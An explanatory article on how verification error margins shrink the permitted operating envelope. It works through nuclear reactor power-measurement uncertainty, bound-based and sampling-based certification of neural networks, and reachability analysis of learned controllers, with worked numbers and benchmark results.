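# How verification error margins shrink the usable operating envelope of AI systems

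## What a verification margin is and how it reduces what a system may do

A verification margin is the gap between the estimated limit of a system's safe operation and the stricter limit its operator enforces. Every test, measurement or proof of safety has some error, and the margin covers it. Engineers have long kept such margins for power stations and aircraft, and AI developers now keep them for learned controllers that steer machines and for language models that must refuse some requests. In each case, the margin excludes some safe behaviour along with unsafe behaviour.

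The basic calculation is short. Suppose that a quantity must stay at or below a limit L, and that the operator has only an estimate of it, which may be wrong by as much as e in either direction. An estimate of exactly L is then compatible with a true value of L + e. To be certain of respecting the limit, the operator has to require

estimate ≤ L − e,

because the true value is then at most (L − e) + e = L. The operator loses every state whose estimate falls between L − e and L, including the ones that are safe. In terms of true values the loss can reach twice as far down. If the meter happens to read high by the full e, a state only just above L − 2e already shows as more than L − e, and the operator has to stop there.

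### Reactor power and the two per cent

Nuclear power is an unusually clear example because the regulator wrote e into law as a number. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor up to a maximum heat output. The plant's owner must show by calculation that the emergency cooling would be adequate if the reactor lost its coolant while running. From 1974, the standard method for that calculation, Appendix K to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, required owners to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. The extra 2% allowed for error in measuring power. If an owner had shown that the cooling was adequate at some power A, the reactor could therefore be licensed only up to A/1.02.

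Operators calculate a reactor's heat output from a heat balance over the steam plant, which depends heavily on the flow of feedwater. They traditionally measure that flow with a venturi, a narrowed length of pipe, using the drop in pressure across it. Ultrasonic meters, which time pulses of sound through the moving water, were expected to have a smaller error. In 1999 the owner of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas obtained an exemption from the 2% margin on the basis of such a meter, and the NRC expected more requests like it. Its final rule, *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), kept 102% as the default but let owners assume less, down to 100%, if they could show that the lower figure covered the error of their instruments. Both options were still in force in August 2026, according to *Appendix K to Part 50* in the eCFR, the government's continually updated text of the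 regulations.

In a worked example the NRC (2007) gave owners, a plant that can substantiate an uncertainty of 0.5% may raise its licensed power by 1.5%. Such increases are called measurement uncertainty recapture, and the largest in NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* is 1.7%. For a plant that sends out 1,000 megawatts of electricity, a 1.6% gain is 16 megawatts, or about 140,000 megawatt-hours over a year at full output. Real gains are about that size. Power Magazine reported that Duke Energy would raise a reactor near Charlotte, North Carolina, from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts, mainly by measuring feedwater flow more accurately.

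In 2014 the NRC raised the limit on each of the four reactors at the Braidwood and Byron stations in Illinois from 3,586.6 to 3,645 megawatts of heat, based on a power uncertainty of 0.37%. The old limit plus its 2% margin (3,586.6 × 1.02) and the new limit plus 0.37% (3,645 × 1.0037) both come to about 3,658 megawatts. The accident analysis therefore has to assume the same power as before, but the smaller margin lets the reactors run closer to it.

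### Safe, certified and permitted

Most AI systems have no single quantity to limit, like heat output, so it helps to restate the calculation in terms of sets. The *true safe set* is all the situations in which the system would behave acceptably, whether or not anyone can show it. The *certified set* is the part of the true safe set that a verification method can show to be acceptable at a stated level of assurance. The *operating envelope* is the set of situations, inputs or requests in which the operator allows the system to act at full capability. An operator who insists on proof has to keep the envelope within the certified set, while one who doesn't can extend it further by accepting some bad cases. A *false positive* is an acceptable case that the check blocks, and a *false negative* is an unacceptable case that it lets through.

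In a hypothetical example, 1,000 situations have true values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The limit is 90, so the true safe set has 900 members. At every level, the meter reads too high by its full error in half of the situations and too low by the same amount in the other half.

| Meter error | Highest reading allowed | Situations allowed | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
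| 5 | 90 (no margin) | 900 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 85 | 850 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 880 | 20 | 0 |

Without a margin, the envelope is as large as the true safe set, but 25 of the situations in it are unsafe. A margin of 5 removes all 25 but raises the number of blocked safe situations from 25 to 50. All 50 have true values between 80 and 90 that the meter read high. With the better meter in the last row, 30 of these 50 are allowed again.

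How much a margin takes away also depends on where the useful situations lie. If 500 of the 1,000 had fallen between 80 and 90, the same margin of 5 would have blocked 250 of them. Reactors are an extreme case, because a plant that runs at full power loses its 2% all the time.

### Where the error comes from

The number e usually combines looseness in the method, the effect of a limited number of samples, a mismatch between test and real conditions, and a deliberate buffer. These have different remedies.

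Looseness is the gap between the bound that a method guarantees and the true worst case. Appendix K's bound is very loose because analysts must combine the most unfavourable distribution of power in the core with the most damaging single failure of cooling equipment, among other pessimistic choices. Experiments after 1974 suggested that Appendix K overstated the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit. The NRC estimates that a 1% change in power shifts that temperature by only about 15°F, so the 2% margin for measurement accounted for about 30°F, far less than the looseness in the rest of the calculation. Better models and more computation can reduce looseness because the true worst case is milder than the bound implies. Under the eCFR text, owners may replace the Appendix K method with a realistic model if they assess its uncertainties and show a high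 probability of meeting the safety criteria. Further trials of the system don't tighten a loose bound unless someone uses the results to build a better model.

Limited samples require a margin even when the method has no slack. Under the NRC's review plan, there should be a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod will not reach the point where heat transfer to the water deteriorates. The confidence level is needed because a finite set of tests can give a misleading result. If a system fails in 5% of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 tests without a failure are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than 5% of cases. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1% takes 299 such tests, and fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even a flawless system would need this many. More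 data reduces this part of the margin, but each tenfold improvement requires about ten times as many tests.

Those figures hold only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. In 1999 Byron and Braidwood began correcting their venturis with an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow. Byron then reached a higher output than Braidwood, although the units are identical. After a long investigation the owner, Exelon, concluded that the meters were wrong and that all four reactors had run above their licensed power. The worst case was Byron 1, which reached up to 102.6%, according to *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant* (Crane, 2004), a notice to staff from the company's chief nuclear officer. That is more than the 102% in the accident analysis. Exelon found that the reactors had nonetheless stayed within their safety criteria, and the NRC attributed the small effect of such episodes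 to conservatism elsewhere in the analyses.

NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) put the number of US reactors using the Crossflow meter at 30, including 13 that used it to justify a higher licensed power. In 2007 the agency suspended its approval of the meter for new uses. The first weakness it listed was the assumption that a laboratory calibration also holds in the plant. More laboratory runs would have made the calibration more precise, but they would not have made it apply any better to the plant.

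Measurements in the plant itself can reduce a mismatch, and so can a good model of how plant and laboratory differ. The competing meter that Exelon later installed was also calibrated at room temperature, where the Reynolds number, which characterises the flow, is about a tenth of its value in the plant. The maker therefore calculated a separate allowance for extrapolating to plant conditions. NRC staff accepted this allowance because the calibration factor barely changed over that range, according to a draft evaluation that an Exelon engineer returned with comments (Holden, 2014, *Braidwood/Byron MUR Package for Proprietary and Factual Error Review*).

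Some of the mismatch cannot be eliminated in advance. In 2011 Byron 1 started up with the new meter and began injecting an anti-deposit chemical that only Byron and Braidwood used. Over the next few months, readings from several other instruments drifted up by 0.2% to 0.3% while the new meter held steady. Troubleshooting ended in April 2012 without finding a clear cause. The NRC staff judged the meter sound, partly because the discrepancy was smaller than the uncertainty already allowed for.

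A deliberate buffer differs because it covers no particular error that anyone has estimated. For Braidwood and Byron, the calculated uncertainty was 0.345%, which would have justified an increase of about 1.655%. As Holden noted, Exelon added some margin of its own and asked for 1.63%. Better meters, data or computers don't remove such a buffer. Somebody has to decide to give it up, and it helps to know why it was there. The NRC could not tell at first why the 2% margin was there. The phrase "such uncertainties as instrumentation error" in the 1974 text left room for other uncertainties, and the agency searched the old hearing record but found no reason for choosing 2% rather than some other number. It had to infer that the figure was meant to cover only measurement error.

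When several errors are independent, engineers often combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. One analysis in the Byron inquiry gave uncertainties of 0.3% for the meter and 0.55% for an estimate from other instruments, which combine to √(0.3² + 0.55²), or about 0.63%. Eliminating the smaller error would reduce the total only to 0.55%. Reducing any error but the largest therefore tends to recover little of the margin. A constant bias, such as a calibration that is off in the plant by the same amount every day, has to be added in full instead.

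### A narrower margin and a changed limit

In the example of the 1,000 situations, a better meter enlarged the envelope from 850 to 880 by moving the enforced line closer to the unchanged limit, and it let nothing unsafe through. The operator could also have reached 880 with the old meter by raising the limit from 90 to 93, which would have raised the enforced line with it and allowed readings up to 88. But by the original limit, 15 of those 880 situations would be unsafe, and the check would still block 35 safe ones.

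Raising a limit can be sound, for instance when the system itself has become stronger, but it needs a different justification from recapturing margin through better measurement. Reactor licensing separates the two. In NRC's *Types of Power Uprates*, recapture through better measurement stays below 2%. Even a perfect meter could recover no more than that 2% at each plant. "Stretch" increases of up to about 7% use capacity already in the plant's design, and "extended" increases of up to 20% require significant changes to equipment such as turbines and transformers. A single approval can contain both recapture and a raised limit. For example, the 15% increase at each of two Turkey Point reactors in 2012 consisted of a 13.0% uprate and a 1.7% recapture. The entries that the NRC table marks as recapture add up to roughly 3,460 megawatts of heat, about a seventh of the 24,089 gained from all uprates.

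A narrower margin has drawbacks. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, argued in 2000 that better measurement improves safety by making a plant less likely to exceed the power assumed in its analysis. The NRC did not accept that conclusion. A plant that uses its better meter to run at higher power may give up a little of its overall safety margin, which the agency thought tolerable because the increases were small. The plant may also run at the higher power only while it has evidence that its measurements are accurate enough. If the better meter fails, the operator has to use another instrument, account for that instrument's error, and possibly reduce power.

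The same ambiguity arises when a developer announces that a language model now refuses fewer requests, as has happened with misuse filters. Refusals may have fallen because the developer built a classifier that separates harmless from forbidden requests more accurately, or because it took some requests off the forbidden list. To find out which, someone has to count the requests that now get through but would have been forbidden under the old standard.

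## Bounds on neural networks: why they are loose and what tightening them costs

A neural network is a fixed formula, so an exact calculation could in principle find its worst output and remove the need for a margin, but the formula is usually too large. A typical question is whether an image classifier still gives the right label if every pixel may change by up to some amount ε. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, which in practice means that computing time can grow exponentially with network size. Verification tools therefore calculate a bound that certainly covers the worst case but may overshoot it. If the bound crosses the safety limit, the tool cannot certify those inputs, even when the network behaves well on all of them.

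### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and carries them through the network layer by layer. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. An input that can vary by ε around its central value adds |w|ε to the variation of a sum in which its weight is w, and the contributions from all the inputs add up. Many networks then apply a ReLU to each sum, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The method applies the ReLU to the lower and upper limits separately. The last layer's limits enclose every output the network can produce for inputs within the starting limits.

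*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) works through the small network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. In this case the interval for y is exact.

The interval method becomes loose when the same input reaches the output by two routes. Suppose two units each copy an input x, and the output is one unit minus the other, so it is always 0. If x lies between −r and r, so does each unit. The interval method uses only these separate ranges, so it allows for combinations that never occur and gives an upper bound of r − (−r) = 2r and a lower bound of −2r. If a safety rule requires the output to stay between −1 and 1, the network satisfies it for every x, but the interval method certifies it only up to r = 0.5.

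Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the bound. On a piece of width w, the calculated difference lies between −w and w, so pieces of width 1 are narrow enough. Covering x from −100 to 100 takes 200 of them. A network with two such inputs needs 200² = 40,000 pieces, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

### Linear bounds and splitting

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds each unit by linear expressions in the network's inputs instead of by two numbers, an approach called linear relaxation. In the copying example, both expressions are x, so they cancel and the bound is exactly 0 for any r. The remaining looseness comes from the ReLUs, whose graph bends at 0. If the sum z entering a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, CROWN encloses the graph between two lines. The upper line runs from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and the lower line is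 αz, with α between 0 and 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes α that give the tightest final bound, which requires repeating the calculation many times.

If the two copying units are replaced with ReLUs, searching for the best slope α tightens the bound. The output is now ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is still always 0, and intervals place it between −r and r. The linear upper bound is (x + r)/2 − αx. It can still reach r when α is 0 or 1, but when α = ½ the x cancels and leaves r/2. If the output must stay within 1, intervals certify the network up to r = 1, and linear bounds with the best slope certify it up to r = 2.

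Splitting removes the rest of the error. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases, both ReLUs are straight in each case and the linear bound is again exactly 0. This method is called branch-and-bound. The tool bounds each case and divides any case whose bound is not good enough. Tools can divide the range of an input when there are few inputs, but for images they usually divide on a ReLU, with one case for a positive sum and another for a negative one. As described in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), the verifier stops dividing a case once its lower bound is above zero. Given enough time, this settles every question, but k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30.

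Earlier verifiers often solved a linear program for each case, which takes more computation than CROWN and runs poorly on graphics processors. In α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, β is a multiplier attached to each split. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust α and β together to tighten the bound, and can process many cases in parallel. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this combination as the basis of the best current verifiers.

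The annual competition for neural network verification tools runs them on rented computers of equal cost, with tasks ranging from image recognition to safety certificates for controllers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in July 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

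One entrant, SuperSimple, served as a baseline and used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. In the four tasks below, α,β-CROWN settled every property, so SuperSimple's results can be compared with the number of properties that truly hold.

| Task | Properties that hold | Proved without splitting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 54 | 39% |
| Sentence classification for chatbots | 418 | 161 | 39% |
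| Aircraft taxiing | 59 | 14 | 24% |
| Malware classification | 121 | 120 | 99% |

An operator who relied on unsplit bounds would have missed about three-fifths of the provable cases in collision avoidance and almost none in malware detection. The collision-avoidance networks are small, with 300 ReLUs and five inputs each. When researchers first verified them in 2017, single properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question.

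The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to how often verification would succeed elsewhere, because the people who propose tasks select the questions. Two of the image tasks, for example, are harder because they leave out images that plain CROWN can already verify. Another task has 60 questions about image classifiers that researchers had trained to be verifiable, and α,β-CROWN settled only 38. The proposer had first run the tool on 10,000 test images for each of the six classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. For the worst of the six, the tool certified 60.28% of images and left 14.33% undecided, so that network could be robust on anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% of the images. An operator who requires proof has to assume the lower figure.

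More computing time narrows that range slowly. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds on a standard set of small photos. For one training method, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the ranking of the best networks did not change. They recommend designing networks that are quick to verify rather than spending more time on the last few images.

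### Training a network to be easy to bound

Certified training tightens the bound by changing the network. Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that if training minimises the worst-case error the intervals allow, the network adapts until they become tight.

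For example, a network that computes 3x − 2x has the same output as one that computes x directly, but for x between −r and r the interval bound is ±5r for the first network and ±r for the second. Ordinary training does not favour either, while training on the bound favours the direct version, with no loss of accuracy in this case. In a large classifier, training on the bound also restricts the weights and switches units off, which can reduce accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured how closely interval bounds match the exact ones, as a sign of how strongly training has constrained a network. The bounds matched much more closely, indicating stronger constraint, in networks trained to withstand larger input changes.

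Training on tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, often produces worse networks than training on intervals. Researchers attribute this to the training objective, which tighter bounds make discontinuous or too sensitive to small changes in the weights. The most successful methods still use intervals but soften them. One of these, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the interval-based error and the error on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a search has altered to fool the network.

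The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes, and lets each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, shift by up to 8 (written 8/255). *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under every allowed change. *Accuracy under attack* counts the images on which a search for a damaging change fails, so it is an upper bound on true robustness.

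| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – |
| Adversarial examples only (EDAC) | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| Interval bounds only | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 benchmark | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |

The last row comes from Ladner and colleagues and the others from Mao and colleagues. Certification at this level lowers standard accuracy by 34 percentage points even with the newest network, and the guarantee covers only about a third of the images.

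The network trained on adversarial examples withstood attack on 42.48% of images, more than any certified network in the table, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The bounds leave almost all of this network's true safe set uncertified, even though that set may well be the largest of the five.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how large a change the network must withstand. For changes of up to 2/255, a network in the 2026 competition reached 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained with MTL-IBP reached 99.18% standard accuracy, only slightly below the 99.50% of an ordinary network. Its certified accuracy was 98.37% for changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

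At 8/255, progress has nearly stopped. The best interval-only result from 2021 was 34.97% certified, half a percentage point below the 2026 figure. Kaulen and colleagues found that the old interval method, when properly tuned, still gave some of the best trade-offs at this size of change. They also found that published results are somewhat inflated because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, accuracy fell.

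### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without bounding the values inside the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an image, add random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, run the network on every copy and choose the most frequent label. The guarantee applies to the classifier this procedure defines, not to the original network.

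Suppose that the network gives the top label to noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Then no change to the image of length less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components. With p = 0.99, for example, R is about 2.33σ. The formula comes from the least favourable network compatible with p, one that separates the labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that network, a change of length d lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above ½ as long as d is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from p alone. A particular network may still be robust further out, but showing that would take more information about it.

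Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues replace it in the formula with a lower confidence bound. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to estimate the bound. They allow a probability of 0.001 that a certificate is wrong. If the lower bound is not above ½, the procedure abstains.

This sampling limits the radius even when every copy receives the same label. If all n samples agree, the lower bound on p is the solution to pⁿ = 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n). The 59 failure-free tests in the previous section come from the same calculation.

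| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

A network that gives the same label to every possible image has no true limit on its certifiable radius, yet 1,000 samples certify it only to 2.46σ. Using 100,000 samples raises the radius by 55%. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, certifying one image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Predicting a label without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 samples.

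Stronger noise also enlarges the radius, since R is proportional to σ, but it makes the images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier had a standard accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, the standard accuracy was 44% and the certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. These radii measure the total length of a change, so they are not directly comparable with the 8/255 limit in the CIFAR-10 tests, which applies to each colour value separately. A change of length 1 can shift 1,000 colour values by 8/255 each, while the CIFAR-10 tests allow all 3,072 values to shift at once, for a total length of up to 1.74.

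### Loose bounds or robustness itself

Robustness itself may cause some of the accuracy loss in certified networks, and better verification could not recover that part. The CIFAR-10 results allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from robustness and how much from verification.

Once the network is trained, loose bounds matter little at a perturbation size of 8/255. In the 2026 network, α,β-CROWN left 1.34% of images undecided, so a perfect verifier could close at most 1.34 points of the 21.7-point gap between standard and certified accuracy. For the images that make up the other 20 or so points, the tool found a change that fools the network.

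The bounds reduce accuracy during training, before verification begins. Adversarial training, which uses no bounds, lowered standard accuracy from 91.27% to 78.95%, or about 12 points. Making the network provable as well lowered it to 57.19%, another 22 points and nearly two-thirds of the total loss. This further loss brought no visible gain in robustness, because the certified network can be robust on at most 36.83% of images (35.49% verified plus 1.34% undecided), compared with 42.48% under attack for the adversarially trained one. The comparison is approximate because different groups trained the two networks and a stronger attack might lower the 42.48% figure.

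Researchers disagree about whether the other 12 points are unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple setting, and argued that robust classifiers learn different features from ordinary ones. In a hypothetical case, one clear feature of an image indicates the right class 90% of the time, and an attacker cannot alter it. The image also has 400 faint features, each averaging +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The average of all 400 indicates the right class 97.7% of the time, but if an attacker can shift each faint feature by 0.2, a classifier that relies on the average is right only 2.3% of the time. A classifier that uses only the clear feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Better bounds would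 not close this gap, because the extra accuracy comes from information that the attacker can reverse.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and finds that smaller changes to an image fool the more accurate ones. Along the curve fitted to the best models, the change needed to fool a model shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. One explanation is that telling similar classes apart, such as dog breeds, requires sensitivity to small details.

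Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent. They found that in real image collections, pictures of different classes lie far enough apart that the allowed changes cannot turn one into another. A function that varies slowly enough around each image could therefore be both accurate and robust. They blame current training methods, which either fail to produce such functions or produce ones that generalize poorly to new images. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, helped robust networks generalize better.

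Much of the disagreement is about whether images resemble the example of the 400 faint features. In that example, the attacker can make a member of one class look like the other in everything but the clear feature. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that photos are different, and the small loss on handwritten digits also supports this view. But separation shows only that a suitable function exists, and training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos may not be enough to find it. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives further simple examples in which robustness and accuracy conflict, but leaves open when to expect such a conflict.

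## Certifying a learned controller: how much of the safe region survives

Unlike an image classifier's output, a controller's output changes the situation it faces next. A drone that tilts too far may be safe at that moment but unable to avoid a wall a second later. To certify a controller, engineers therefore check whether the system will fail from each *state*, meaning the positions, speeds and angles that describe the system at one moment. Reachability analysis gives every state a score that indicates whether failure will follow.

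### Scoring states by how close they come to failure

The score, known as the *value function* V, is the closest the system comes to failure under the best available control. Take a car that is heading for a wall and can only brake, at up to 5 metres per second squared. From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at distance d its value is

V = d − v²/10.

States with V above 0 are safe. At 10 metres per second and 12 metres from the wall, V is 2, because the car can stop with 2 metres to spare. At the same speed but 9 metres from the wall, V is −1, and the car will crash even if it brakes fully.

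Few systems have such a simple formula. The standard method computes V on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Three vehicles, each with two coordinates and a heading, have nine quantities, so a grid with 100 points for each quantity would have 10¹⁸ points. Grids become impractical beyond about five or six quantities, so DeepReach, a method from 2021, trains a neural network to approximate V instead. The network also supplies a controller, which at each moment picks the action that does most to raise the score.

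The network can score a state too low, which only excludes a safe state from the operating envelope, or too high, which can admit a state from which failure is unavoidable. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe a correction δ for scores that are too high. δ is the highest score the network gives any state from which its own controller fails, so every state that scores above δ is safe under that controller.

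The same correction δ applies in every state. Suppose the car's network is accurate except in one high-speed state, which it scores at 3 although the car will crash. Then δ is 3 at every speed, so a car moving at 2 metres per second has to stay more than 3.4 metres from the wall, even though it needs only 0.4 metres to stop.

### Counting failures in simulation

Nobody can find δ exactly, because that would mean checking every state. Lin and Bansal's method therefore relies on sampling. They pick a threshold, draw N random states that score above it, simulate the controller from each one and count the k runs that end in failure. They then solve for ε, an upper limit on the share of the set that is unsafe:

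∑ᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if a share ε of the set were unsafe. When that probability is no more than β, the operator can conclude with confidence 1 − β that the unsafe share is at most ε. Lin and Bansal also prove that conformal prediction, a general way of calibrating learned models, leads to the same inequality.

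If no run fails, only the first term of the sum remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Solving for N gives

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

With β = 10⁻¹⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁵, the numerator is −36.84 and the denominator is about −0.00001, so the smallest whole number of samples is 3,684,118. The same calculation, with looser targets, gives the 59 failure-free tests for a 5% failure rate. Raising the confidence increases the sample count much less than lowering the failure rate does. At 95% confidence, the same ε would take about 300,000 samples, so reducing the chance of a wrong certificate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10¹⁶ multiplies the number of samples by only about 12.

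The formula also works when some runs fail. In one example, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, an observed rate of 0.0198%. The certified limit is 0.021% at 90% confidence and about 0.027% at β = 10⁻¹⁶. With this many samples, the allowance for chance is small even at extreme confidence.

### What a few bad scores cost

An earlier version of the method accepted only sets in which no sampled state failed. For three vehicles that must avoid colliding, it certified 56% of the state space as 99.999% safe. When Lin and Bansal allowed some failures and lowered the assurance to 99.974%, the certified share rose to 81%.

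The stricter standard thus excludes a quarter of the state space to remove a few unsafe states. At most 0.026% of the larger set is unsafe, which is about 0.02% of the whole space. The stricter standard blocks more than 1,000 safe states for each unsafe one it removes.

The loss is so large because the threshold has to exceed the highest score of any failing state in the sample. Raising it also removes every other state with a similar or lower score, including those in regions where the network is accurate. More simulation doesn't help under the no-failure rule, because a larger sample is more likely to include a badly scored state. It therefore certifies a smaller set, although to a higher standard. When the rule allows failures, more samples enlarge the set at a fixed level of assurance, up to a limit that depends on how common the bad scores are.

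Better scores recover more of the safe region. Lin and Bansal simulated the controller from many states and retrained the network to predict how close each run came to failure. They weighted errors on the unsafe side 1,000 times as heavily as errors on the safe side. The retraining changed only the scores, not the controller being certified, so any gain consists of states the controller could already handle.

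Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, improved the scores and the controller together. For a sample of states, they simulated many sequences of control actions, kept the sequence that stayed farthest from failure, and trained the network both to match the result and to satisfy the equation that defines V. The table gives the certified share of the state space in both studies, at 99.99% assurance in the first three rows and 99.9% in the others.

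| System | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | Scores | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | Scores | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | Scores | 0% | 19% |
| Drone between floor and ceiling | Scores and controller | 0% | 24.6% |
| Small race car on a track | Scores and controller | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor avoiding a pillar | Scores and controller | 71.3% | 93.7% |
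| Network of 40 linked variables | Scores and controller | 38.2% | 97.1% |

The rocket with no-go zones is the clearest case of safe states being lost because of the check alone. Its controller could land safely from at least 19% of the states, but the original scores separated these from failing states so poorly that no threshold met the standard.

Feng and colleagues computed the drone's exact safe set on a grid. It covers 26.22% of the state space, so the certified set, at 24.62%, leaves out only about 6% of the truly safe states. The quadrotor has no exact solution to compare with, but 3.09% of its states are already collisions, so at most 96.91% can be safe. These figures describe only short-term safety, since a state counts as safe if the system can avoid failure for 1.2 seconds in the drone's case and 1 second in the others.

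The drone example also shows that a large improvement in average accuracy can still leave the certified set empty. The original network had a mean squared error of 7.81. Training only on about 10 million simulated solutions reduced this to 0.41, but the certified set was still empty. With both kinds of training, the error fell to 0.009 and nearly all of the safe set became certifiable.

Another approach is to train the network to err on the safe side. Ordinary training penalises scores that are too high and too low equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) mainly penalises errors that could make a score too high, with a weaker penalty in the other direction to stop the network from labelling everything unsafe. In a test with two aircraft, one of which tries to hit the other, the exact unsafe set covers 8.6% of the state space. After a correction based on sampled errors, DeepReach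 marked 11.6% as unsafe and the new network marked 9.7%. The excess fell from about 3 percentage points to about 1 because the new network needed a smaller correction.

### Setting aside the states with a known problem

A single threshold is also wasteful when the failures have a recognisable cause. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) simulates a car that meets a person crossing the road. As the person moves, the car updates its estimates of whether they are walking or riding a Segway and which of nine points they are heading for. Its safety filter, which overrides risky driving decisions, stops guarding against possibilities that have become unlikely. The car completed its task in 99.8% of trials, compared with 37.6% when it used a filter that did not learn about the person.

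The drawback is that the car may rule out an action the person then takes. Hu ran 20,000 simulations in which an algorithm had optimised the person's movements to cause failures, partly by misleading the car. With the score threshold at 0.1, 438 runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road. At β = 10⁻⁵, the binomial formula gave a certified safety rate of 97.34%.

Most of these failures occurred when the car misjudged the person. Its inference was wrong in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) were unsafe, compared with 0.5% of the runs where its inference was right. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the certified rate to 98.7%, but did so by excluding all low-scoring states, including those where the car would have judged the person correctly.

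Hu instead trained a classifier to predict, from the starting state, whether the inference would hold throughout the run, then sampled only from states the classifier accepted during verification. With the threshold back at 0.1, failures fell from 438 to 107 in 20,000, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%.

The classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states in a separate test, and the whole procedure's rejection rate can be that low. A single threshold would have to exceed 0.7 to match the 99.21%, and Hu found that it rejected far more starting states at equal assurance. After a rejection, the car can return control to the driver or fall back on a more cautious filter instead of stopping.

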